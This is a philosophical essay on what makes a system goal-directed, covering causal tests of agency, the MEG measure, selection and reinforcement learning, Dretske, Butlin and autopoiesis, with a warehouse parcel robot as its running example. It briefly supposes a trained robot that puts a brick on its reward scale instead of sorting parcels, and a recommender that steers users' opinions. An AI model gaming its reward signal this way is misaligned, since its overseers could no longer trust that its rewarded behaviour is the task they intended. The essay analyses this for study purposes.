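Kenton and colleagues also distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cares where it ends up. But it would stop responding to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means. The cheese is different, because nothing further depends on it in this small model and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. A second condition is that the mouse must stop responding to the cheese's location if its own choice has no effect on anything, which shows that it was responding for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

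This gives a better test of the parcel robot than removing the threat of shutdown and seeing whether it keeps sorting. A robot that sorted only to stay in service might keep sorting out of habit after the threat had gone. Suppose instead that the manager convinces the robot that it will stay in service whatever it does, and an engineer then swaps two chutes and lets the robot register the swap. If the robot changes its pushes so that parcels still reach the right bays, it cares about something other than staying in service, most likely the sorting itself. If it changes its pushes only while its future depends on them, its want to sort was a derived one. Psychologists who study animals use a related method, in which they make an outcome less attractive and see whether the animal still works for it.

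The test can also reveal influence that nobody planned. Some researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would not try to change people's opinions. It would choose content using the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user, without depending directly on the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such models from records of past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to the content, the records would have been different, and so would the model and the recommendations. By their test, the system as a whole is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

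The thermostat adapts only together with its designers, and Kenton and colleagues conclude from such cases that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The thermostat's designers want a warm room. Their goal and its wiring explain everything it does, so we have no reason to credit it with a goal of its own. A robot that an automatic program retrains every night is harder to classify, because no person has to notice that the chutes have moved. Still, the robot adapts only together with the program, and does not adapt on its own during the day.

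A frozen policy can also adapt in one respect. Suppose engineers stop training the robot but leave it a memory of where its last hundred parcels landed, which it has already been trained to use. After a few errors it will start pushing the other way, although its settings have not changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition, treats adaptation as a matter of degree for this sort of reason. It describes language models as adapting to the conversation so far without changing their parameters, while some robotic grippers revise their policy when one finger stops responding properly. Humans can go further and drop a strategy altogether.

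Whether passing the test is enough for a goal depends on how many changes a system can cope with. An engineer could write a rule that makes the robot push right whenever a sensor detects that these two chutes have changed places. The robot would then pass that one test and fail every other. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes agents that make the best possible response to every change. Real animals and robots respond well to some changes and badly to others, so the test gives stronger evidence when researchers try more changes.

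If a robot passes a great many such tests, it meets the stricter version of the action-based theory of desire. On that theory, this is enough for it to want parcels sorted. The conversion argument is unaffected, since a mouse with no interest in cheese could know everything about the ice and still have no reason to change direction.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies each system as an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

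To apply the measure, one needs to know how a creature with the goal would behave, and creatures can pursue the same goal with more or less skill. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible in the situation. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the creature beyond its goal and its competence. "Maximum entropy" is the technical name for this choice. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts what the creature does. For a single decision, the formula is

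MEG = max over m of E[ log m(a | s) − log(1/n) ].

Here s is what the creature observes, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available to it. The model m gives a probability to each action, and E is the average over what the creature actually does. The logarithms are natural. When there are several decisions, we add up the bracketed terms for each one.

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as −1. The model that predicts this mouse best also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of its predictions is

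0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

Someone guessing at random would give each direction a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, and reliable avoidance isn't accidental. They mention that one could give negative scores to behaviour that does worse than chance. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't measure how strongly the mouse wants the cheese.

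For the question of what makes a goal genuine, the more serious limitation is that the score depends on behaviour in one set of circumstances. A frozen robot that chooses between two chutes and gets every parcel right scores 0.69 per parcel for the goal of sorting, the same as the planner. After an engineer swaps the chutes, the planner adjusts and keeps its score. The frozen robot gets every parcel wrong but also keeps its score, unless one uses the version with negative values, which gives it −0.69. A system acting purely from habit can therefore score highly. To tell the two robots apart, one has to swap the chutes or know what would happen if somebody did.

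The measure does deal well with outcomes beyond a system's control. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal its actions cannot affect. The robot cannot affect the weather, so it will not count as directed at sunny weather, however consistently it ranks sunny weather above rain.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can understand a system from three stances. From the physical stance, we predict the robot's movements from the currents in its motors. From the design stance, we predict them from what its parts are for. From the intentional stance, we treat the robot as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will push the medicine towards bay four because it wants the medicine there and believes that the left chute leads there. Dennett held that we are justified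 in describing a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it.

On this view, the marble has no goal, because simple mechanics predicts everything it does and crediting it with a desire to reach the bottom of the bowl adds nothing. But the view also seems to make goals depend on who is doing the predicting. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already given mixed answers on this point. They define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that people may interpret as directed to a goal, but they insist that the purpose of a voluntary act, such as drinking from a glass, is "a physiological fact".

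Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system counts as an agent only relative to a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four standard conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice. When a person pokes something with a stick, one can draw the agent's boundary to include the stick or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables one puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive only if any change in output counts as adapting.

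The argument about goals is the most troubling of the four. One can describe any system that produces outputs as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Formally, if a goal gives every outcome a value of zero, every course of action is equally good, so any behaviour is perfect for that goal. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, for instance that a goal should be useful for prediction. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

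An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that the goals attributed to a system can depend on the choice of variables. In a common design for learning systems, one component (the "critic") predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the "actor") uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram of this design contains two agents with different aims. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. A coarser diagram contains one agent, which tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams but reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. So a system's goals can have more than one correct description, even though some descriptions are wrong.

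Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their arguments about MEG, there is no cheese on the grid, so every way of moving about is equally good for getting it, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching for cheese. They grant that MEG gives both mice a score of 0, but object that since 0 is also the highest score available there, all behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. This is not very convincing, because behaviours can be equal in that none of them is directed at the cheese. But the example does show that MEG can't detect a search that has no chance of success, so the cat at the empty mousehole is still a problem.

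Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learnt. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different settings can produce the same behaviour, but they acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the result. A network that sorts points into two groups is also an odd choice for studying goals, because it has no effects on the world to adjust to.

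Rajcic and Søgaard's best argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that would relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can offer it cream cheese or move the cheese to another grid, but each result still fits more than one description of the goal. For this reason among others, Rajcic and Søgaard think that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They don't reject such measurements, but would like researchers to state the assumptions behind them.

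*Goal attributions in biology* discusses whether statements about the goals of living things are objective truths, signs of anthropomorphic bias or useful heuristics. Bedau defends a realist answer with three objections to the idea that a system has a goal only relative to human interests. If that idea were right, there would have been no goals before there were humans, and undiscovered forms of life, in which nobody takes an interest, would have no goals either. Someone could also take a keen interest in whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without thereby giving it a goal. These objections are effective against a view based on what people happen to care about, but less so against Dennett's, because behaviour can follow a pattern that would help anyone who tried to predict it, even if nobody ever does.

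A realist can better reply to Abel and colleagues by accepting the reference frames and denying that they make goals subjective. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. We have to choose a frame, but once we have, the answer doesn't depend on us. Similarly, we have to choose between the parcel robot alone and the robot together with the program that retrains it at night. We can then swap the chutes and see whether the chosen system adapts, and the result may surprise us. This also resolves the puzzle of the broken thermostat. Its output stays the same whatever the temperature and whatever effect that output has on the room, so it would stay the same even if it no longer brought the room to 20 degrees.

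This reply doesn't remove the problem of how finely to describe a goal, but that problem applies to people too. A man who goes out for a mango may never have considered whether a tin of mango slices would do. There may be no fact about whether he wanted a fresh mango in particular or mango in any form, but it is a fact that he wanted a mango more than a newspaper. The robot's goal could be vague in the same way. If someone sticks a label for bay four on a parcel that belongs in bay two, we can find out whether the robot follows the label or the contents. In other cases, nothing about the robot will determine what it was trying to do.

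## Behaviour that exists because of its past effects: selection and reward learning

The strongest reply to the conversion argument comes from evolution. Before any creature could foresee anything, bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants than bacteria that didn't, and they didn't have to want descendants to do so. The descendants inherited the tendency to swim towards food, and after many generations some of them were animals that get hungry. If this history explains why animals want food, then consequences have produced wants in a line of creatures that started with none.

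Anyone who makes this reply also has to show that selection can produce wants, because many of the things it has produced, such as kidneys, are not wants.

### Wright's formula and Boorse's hose

The philosopher Larry Wright offered a definition of acting for a goal that leaves room for selection. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, quotes it. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if

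(i) B tends to bring about G, and
(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998) finds the same account in Charles Taylor, who published it twelve years before Wright.

Pushing left tends to land medicine parcels in bay four, and the trained parcel robot pushes left because such pushes did that during training. By Wright's formula, it pushes left for the sake of getting parcels into bay four. This holds even if today's parcel slips, because pushes of that kind usually work. Crouching at mouseholes has brought cats far more mice than birds, and if that is why the cat crouches at the empty mousehole, then by the same formula it is after a mouse.

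Condition (ii) covers more than selection. The planner that an engineer wrote this morning also pushes left because pushing left tends to work, but it does so by predicting the result. It counts in the formula's favour that it covers both cases, since we ordinarily describe both as doing something "in order to" get a result. But the formula does not distinguish them, and the difference matters here because the conversion argument applies to the planner's predictions and not to the other robot's training. The formula also has trouble with hopeless projects. A man who digs for the fountain of youth does so for the sake of eternal youth, though digging has no tendency to produce it.

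Christopher Boorse found a more damaging problem in 1976, which Garson (2017) retells in *Against Organizational Functions*. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it, so the leak stays. The leak tends to knock out scientists and is still there because it does, but nobody thinks it is there for the sake of knocking them out. Boorse was attacking Wright's parallel definition of function, on which the function of X is Z if X results in Z and is there because it does. The example works just as well against the formula for goals. Suppose the robot's loose joint drops parcels on the feet of any mechanic who comes to tighten it, so that mechanics stop coming. The robot keeps dropping parcels because this drives mechanics away, but it does not have the goal of hitting their feet.

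As Garson explains, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan each concluded that functions require natural selection or something comparable to it. The leak lasted, but it didn't spread at the expense of other leaks. The robot's habit of pushing left is different because the robot tried various pushes in training, and the reward made some more common and others rarer.

Requiring that a behaviour keep itself going in several different ways might be a simpler way to exclude the hose, but Garson objects that panic disorder would still meet the requirement. Someone who has had a panic attack starts watching for odd sensations, mistakes a little light-headedness for a heart attack, and panics again. If a yoga posture set off the first attack, she also avoids that posture, so she never learns that it was harmless. Her attacks perpetuate themselves by at least two routes, but it would be strange to say that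 she has them for the sake of becoming more watchful.

### The law of effect

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. A cat would scratch and bite at everything until it happened to work the loop or lever, and then it got out and ate. Over many trials it escaped faster, usually without any sudden insight. Thorndike explained this with the law of effect, which Green states in *The Law of Effect* as the principle that behaviour followed by positive consequences is more likely to recur.

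Thorndike called positive consequences satisfying, and he defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to get or keep. This comes close to saying that the animal wants it, so Thorndike's version of the law of effect seems to presuppose wants, as a defender of the conversion argument would expect. Skinner avoided this by calling an event a reinforcer if it strengthens the behaviour it follows, whatever the animal's attitude to it. The risk is that "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" then becomes true by definition. The usual answer is that once we know that fish strengthens loop-pulling in hungry cats, we can predict that it will also strengthen lever-pressing, and that prediction could be false.

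Skinner uses natural selection to explain how fish became a reinforcer. On this account, nothing had to want food before food could start to matter. A species can eat a food simply because eating it helped its ancestors survive, even if the food doesn't reinforce anything. But once evolution has made animals susceptible to reinforcement by food, individuals can acquire new ways of gathering it, and eventually of growing it. Reinforcement can then build complicated behaviour in stages, as when a trainer strengthens rough approximations first and then requires closer ones. Natural selection similarly builds an organ from simpler versions, each with its own survival value.

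Skinner thought that explaining behaviour by its past consequences made goals unnecessary. On his account, a species has eyes because some of its ancestors saw better and were more likely to pass on the variation, not in order to see better. Likewise, the consequences of learned behaviour "are not what the behavior is now for", and only resemble the consequences that shaped it. He also thought that past consequences change people, rather than leaving a stored record that people look up when they act. *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* defends the related view that reinforcement and natural selection are neither mechanistic nor teleological.

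Wright and Skinner could agree about everything that happened to the trained robot and still disagree about whether it pushes left "in order to" do anything. Skinner's description seems more accurate if the robot keeps pushing left after someone swaps the chutes, but it is harder to accept for a cat that takes a new route to its bowl when someone shuts the kitchen door.

Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that something like Thorndike's law will survive the decline of behaviourism. Psychologists have to explain intelligence without assuming it somewhere else, for instance in a clever little man inside the head. A process that tries things and keeps whatever works meets this requirement. The trials can also happen inside a creature, which then acts only on the options that pass. Kerr (2006) calls this "generate and test", and adds that it is efficient only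 if the generator already favours plausible candidates.

The same requirement applies to wanting. If every explanation of a want appeals to another want, wanting itself remains unexplained. Selection can avoid this problem, but an inner test needs a standard for what passes. The robot's planner generates possible pushes and rejects those that don't end in "sorted". This selects among pushes without changing the standard. Inner selection can therefore explain how a system finds clever ways to meet its standard, but explaining where the standard came from requires looking at whatever built the tester.

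### Dretske on beliefs and desires

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is the most detailed attempt to explain beliefs and desires in terms of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. At first, this state only indicates the pellets, as smoke indicates fire, and has no special connection with pecking. The bird explores by pecking at various things. Red pellets taste good, so pecking while in this state tends to be rewarded, and learning strengthens the connection between the state and pecking. If the state had indicated gravel, the connection would not have formed.

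Through learning, the state has thus come to cause pecking because it indicates red pellets. Dretske holds that from then on the state has the function of indicating red pellets, and that it can be wrong, as when the bird pecks at a red bead. He is willing to say that the bird believes there is a pellet in front of it.

The bead triggers the peck, but the earlier pellets explain why that state leads to pecking rather than preening. Dretske calls the first kind of cause "triggering" and the second, which includes past consequences, "structuring". Similarly, pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, while the electrician's work explains why the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage.

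A bird that believes pecking produces pellets won't peck for them when it is full. Dretske treats a desire as an internal state that determines which results reinforce behaviour. When the bird is hungry, getting food reinforces whatever it has just done, and when it is thirsty, getting water does the same. On this view, hunger is a desire for food because it makes food reinforcing. Other desires can derive from these basic ones through beliefs about what leads to what.

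On this account, the conversion argument is right about the life of an individual bird but wrong about the evolutionary history of birds. A bird can't begin to learn unless something reinforces its behaviour, and nothing can do that unless the bird is already in a state that makes it reinforcing. The pellets gave a hungry bird a new habit, but its capacity for hunger came from natural selection, which didn't require any bird to want anything first.

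Dennett asked Dretske why the connections have to come from learning, when evolution or an engineer could also set them up. Dretske had in mind cases such as the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season and cause the change, and natural selection presumably gave it that role because the change benefited the plant. Hardly anyone would say that the plant believes it is summer. Requiring learning correctly rules out such a belief, but Butlin, who accepts the requirement for the sake of argument, admits that fully justifying it would take more argument.

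*Content, intention, and explanation* raises another difficulty. Even if Dretske can explain single pieces of behaviour, he may not be able to explain long sequences whose parts make sense only as contributions to a later goal. The bird tastes the pellet as soon as it pecks, but the parcel robot has to pick up a parcel and carry it across the warehouse before it earns a reward for putting it down. If a reward strengthened only the action just before it, the robot would not learn to pick up the parcel or carry it.

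### How value travels backwards

Computer scientists solved a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do. In one common method, the robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. Later rewards count for less. After each action, it calculates the error in its estimate:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

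Here R is the reward the robot has just received, γ is the discount on later reward, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. If the error is positive, things turned out better than the robot estimated, so it raises the old estimate.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a parcel down in the right bay and no reward for anything else. γ is 0.9, and all the estimates start at 0. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the robot corrects the whole error each time, though real systems usually correct only part of it.

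On the first delivery, the errors for picking up and carrying are 0. The error for putting down is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimated value rises to 1. On the second delivery, carrying leads to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 1, so the error for carrying is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On the third, the error for picking up is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. After that, all the errors are 0, and the estimated values are 0.81 for picking up, 0.9 for carrying and 1 for putting down.

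The robot will now pass up a smaller reward that comes sooner. If throwing the parcel onto the nearest pile earned 0.5 at once and ended the job, the robot would still pick it up for delivery, because 0.81 is more than 0.5. With a discount of 0.5, picking it up would be worth only 0.25, and the robot would throw the parcel. In both cases the robot only compares numbers it learned from past deliveries and doesn't need to picture the bay in advance.

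If the final reward is 0, every error is 0, and the values of all three actions stay at 0 however many parcels the robot delivers. If the reward is −1, the values end up at −0.81, −0.9 and −1. The discount passes existing value back to earlier actions but, like the threat of shutdown, doesn't create any.

Haas's *Reinforcement learning* explains the difference between reward and expected value with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has expected value because it leads to the coffee. These look very much like a final want and a derived one, so perhaps the conversion argument still holds for the robot, with reward supplying the final want the robot was supposed to lack.

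### Is the reward a want in disguise?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto encourage this suspicion. Their "reward hypothesis", which Haas quotes, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the total reward one expects to receive. If so, a system with a reward function (the rule that assigns rewards to outcomes) has a goal from the start, and training only teaches it how to achieve that goal.

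On the first morning of training, the reward function already assigns 1 to a delivered parcel, while the robot waves its arm about at random. Nothing is moving the robot towards bay four yet, so it doesn't want to get parcels there. Later its estimates will move it. The reward function helps to produce those estimates, but the function can run on a separate computer, and the engineers can delete it when training ends. One could say that the robot and the training program together want parcels delivered, since together they get better at it every week. But that want would belong to the larger system, and the robot could keep delivering without the rest of that system.

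In machine learning, as Haas notes, researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. So the engineer wanted something before the robot did, and without that want the robot might never have sorted parcels. But this doesn't rescue the conversion argument, because the engineer's want doesn't show that the robot had to start with one of its own.

Animals have no engineer to assign their rewards, so they must somehow turn experiences such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace into rewards themselves. Haas attributes this puzzle to Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who call it the paradox of reward. Evolved mechanisms may produce the rewards for food and water, perhaps by tracking what the body needs. People may also set their own targets, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and find it rewarding to get closer to them.

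The evolved mechanisms come only from natural selection, which has no reward function. Some creatures leave more descendants than others, but nothing signals when they do or compares their number with a target. A defender of the conversion argument can look for a disguised want in the engineer, the training program or the animal's reward system, but natural selection has no part that could contain one.

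### When the reward stops

Suppose the manager switches off the reward but lets the robot keep learning. On the next delivery, putting the parcel down produces an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and its value falls to 0. Carrying loses its value on the following delivery, and picking up loses its value on the one after that. Animals also tend to give up a learned behaviour when the reward stops, which psychologists call extinction.

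If the engineers freeze the robot's settings before the reward stops, it will keep delivering parcels until its motors wear out. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests that such a robot usually has no goal, since it won't adapt on its own. Butlin disagrees. He thinks an output is an action if it results from learning that took account of where outputs lead. Ending the training doesn't change what caused the robot's current behaviour, so on his view it is still an agent. It became one gradually, as learning came to explain more of what it did.

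A woman who absent-mindedly drives to her old house a week after moving is trying to get home. We know this partly from how she learned the route, which supports Butlin. But she will turn round when she sees a stranger's car in the drive, whereas the frozen robot might fill the wrong bay for years after a chute swap. By then it is implausible to say that it is trying to sort parcels. Butlin notes that his account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed from habitual behaviour in animals, so the frozen robot can have a goal in his sense while acting purely from habit.

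### Butlin's criterion for agents

Butlin's own objection to Dretske uses the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Engineers trained it by supervised learning, using pictures labelled with the correct answer. For each picture, AlexNet gave a probability to each of 1,000 categories, and the training program then adjusted its settings to make the correct label more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity inside it correlated with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern cause the answer "panda" because of this correlation. This satisfies all of Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

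According to Butlin, AlexNet does not have to deal with the effects of its answers, because the label it gives one picture doesn't change which picture comes next. But when the robot picks up a parcel, it then has to act while holding one, and it has to learn which situations are worth getting into. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

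DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, is an agent on this account because it learns some moves that score nothing immediately but lead to points later. A simpler program that averages the total reward following each move also qualifies, even if it never represents where its moves lead. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify, because its choices don't change its situation.

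A language model trained only to predict the next word doesn't either, since its guesses in training have no effect on the text it sees next. When people use such a model to write, it receives its own words back as input, but it hasn't learned to exploit this. Butlin notes that developers sometimes train language models further by reinforcement learning, so his conclusion about the basic model may not apply to them.

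The criterion has some odd results because it depends on a system's history rather than its present behaviour. Suppose an engineer records what the trained robot does in every situation and uses supervised learning to make a second robot copy it. The two robots would now push the same way in any circumstances, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the copying process didn't depend on where the pushes lead. He also denies that planners are agents if a programmer supplied their model of the world, since they haven't learned anything. That excludes the planner from this morning, which adjusts when the chutes change places, but includes the frozen robot, which doesn't. This may be right as an account of standards of success, because the frozen robot is, in a reasonable sense, failing when it fills the wrong bay. But it seems to be the wrong way round as an account of which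 robot wants parcels sorted.

A robot can combine the two abilities. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners which search forward through a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. One such method, R-Max, keeps a table of where each action leads and another of how much reward each situation brings. It works out the results of every sequence of actions up to a certain length and begins the best one. If someone swaps the chutes, a robot using this method can correct its first table and find the right push on its next search, without waiting for new rewards to change the value of each push. It seems natural to say that its reason for pushing left is that the left chute leads to bay four.

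The conversion argument applies again to this robot because it predicts the effects of its actions. If every figure in its reward table is 0, it has no reason to prefer one push to another.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and greets Davidson's friends. If he is thirsty, he goes to the bathroom tap, and if that is dry, he tries the kitchen. Yet neither learning nor natural selection has shaped anything he does.

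If wanting requires the right history, Swampman doesn't want a drink. Davidson himself denied that Swampman would have any thoughts. Butlin accepts that he would not immediately be an agent, which is a little easier to accept because he would start learning from his successes and failures straight away. Defenders of historical theories can add that a theory of real creatures needn't respect our intuitions about coincidences that never happen.

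A less spectacular case involves robots. A factory can copy one robot's trained settings to a thousand others, and the copies presumably have the right history, because the original's training explains their settings. Suppose a power surge scrambles an untrained robot's memory and happens to leave it with exactly the same settings. A year of testing could reveal no difference between this robot and the copies. If the copies want parcels sorted and this robot doesn't, then whether a robot wants something makes no difference to anything it will ever do.

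Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people can have identical red skin, but only one is sunburnt if only one got it from the sun. Both are still burnt, because being burnt doesn't require any particular history. Wanting seems more like being burnt, since Swampman's present state is enough to explain why he tries the second tap. This doesn't weaken the reply to the conversion argument, because selection can explain why a system has a want without being part of what a want is, just as the sun can explain a burn without being part of what a burn is.

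### What selection favours and what a creature wants

Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar, presumably because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit were better fed and left more descendants. But a child eating sweets doesn't want nourishment or descendants. Skinner observed that once food has become a reinforcer, it also strengthens the eating of unhealthy foods. So even when selection produces a want, the want can be for something other than the effect that selection favoured. Wright's formula doesn't allow for this, because it identifies the goal with the effect that explains the behaviour.

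The same gap can appear in training. Suppose a scale under bay four sends the robot its reward whenever a parcel lands there. In training, three things always happened together: the parcel reached the right bay, something pressed the scale, and the robot received its reward. The training record alone doesn't show which of these the robot now wants, if it wants any of them. The manager could test this by leaving a brick within reach. If the robot puts it on the scale, she has some reason to think the robot never wanted sorted parcels.

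Another possibility is that selection has given the robot only functions. Butlin argues that any feature has a function if selection or learning preserved it for its effects, while goals belong to whole systems and require the more specific kind of learning he describes. A heart can do its job well or badly, but it isn't an agent. The frozen robot shows that even this kind of learning can produce something more like a heart's function than a desire. When a valve fails, the heart may beat faster, but it won't switch to another way of moving the blood, whereas a thirsty dog with an empty bowl will go and drink from the pond. Natural selection produced both the heart and the dog, so existing because of past effects can't be what distinguishes them.

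## Consequences for the system itself: survival and need

A thirsty dog that never finds water will die. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about biology in the mid-twentieth century, thought facts like this are why anything matters to the dog at all. In his view, outcomes matter only to a system with something to lose. By that standard, a warehouse robot has no goals if nothing that happens in the warehouse is good or bad for the robot itself, even if it was trained and adjusts its pushes when the chutes change places.

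His proposal relies on stakes. These have so far looked like the least promising sense of "consequences", because a robot can be indifferent to shutdown. Jonas and his successors think living things can't be indifferent in that way, because of how their bodies work.

### Organisms that make themselves

An organism keeps its form only by constantly taking in new matter and getting rid of old, and it dies if this exchange stops for good. A statue, by contrast, keeps its shape without doing anything, because it keeps the same matter. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, quote Jonas's remark that the existence of organisms is "their own achievement". Jonas's followers call existence that depends on the organism's own activity precarious.

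Weber and Varela combine this idea with a theory of self-production, or autopoiesis, which Varela and Humberto Maturana developed in Chile in the early 1970s. A self-producing system is a network of processes that make components. These components continually regenerate the network and mark the system off from its surroundings as a unit. In a cell, for example, the metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients from drifting away. The parcel robot is not self-producing, because it makes none of its own parts.

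Immanuel Kant described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. He thought that people have to regard organisms as having purposes but can't know whether they do. Weber and Varela think biology can now go further, because a self-producing system has a purpose, to keep itself going, that doesn't depend on any observer. Other things acquire value from this purpose. Sugar, for example, becomes food rather than just a molecule when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. Jonas wrote that "life says 'Yes!' to itself", and suggested that value entered the universe through mortality.

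Weber and Varela also claim that even a single cell has a subjective point of view, which is a large step. They acknowledge that one can describe the cycle of membrane and metabolism entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, and their case for adding a point of view depends partly on our own experience of being alive. They also deny that a many-celled animal produces itself the way a cell does, and say that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. To explain why a dog wants water, they would need to say much more about the dog's brain.

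Another worry is that precariousness is too common. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it too exists only because of what it does, but hardly anyone thinks that wax matters to a flame. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) use flames, hurricanes and thermostats to argue that persistence is not enough for agency. They ask whether a system regenerates the structures that channel its own activity as these decay. A cell does this with its enzymes and membranes, but a flame does not make its own wick.

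### What self-production leaves out

Self-production either continues or stops. A well-fed cell and a cell an hour from starvation are both producing themselves, so by this measure neither is doing better. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argues that self-production therefore can't explain why a cell would act to improve its situation. He adds a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect, at least in some circumstances, whether it is heading towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it can change direction before it reaches them.

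Suppose a cell dies when its energy falls below 2. Its energy is now 5 and is falling by 1 every hour, so it has about three hours left. An adaptive cell responds to the fall, for instance by swimming until it reaches more sugar. Another living cell in the same situation might carry on as before until it dies, even though it has just as much to lose.

Di Paolo's version of the theory adds adaptivity, which is close to sensitivity to effects. This version is more plausible than one that relies on stakes alone, because it includes a present mechanism that responds to the stakes.

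### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn these ideas into conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. The first is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody uses them together. A robot is more unified, but whether it is working properly still depends on what its designer or user finds useful. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this regress by pointing to systems that, like cells, define their own boundaries. This offers an answer to Abel and colleagues, who argued that an agent's boundary depends on an arbitrary choice.

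Next, an agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. It doesn't have to supply most of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but still acts, because it steers with slight movements of its wings.

The remaining condition is normativity. The system must regulate its activity by its own norms, which are standards by which that activity can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from within the patient's body, but she isn't regulating them by any norm, so they are not actions. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) draws a related distinction between goals and equilibria. A marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, but it doesn't fail at anything if someone holds it halfway up.

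Simple precursors of cells can meet all three conditions, and in principle something that isn't alive could too. On the resulting definition, an agent is a self-maintaining organisation that helps sustain itself by adjusting how it interacts with its environment.

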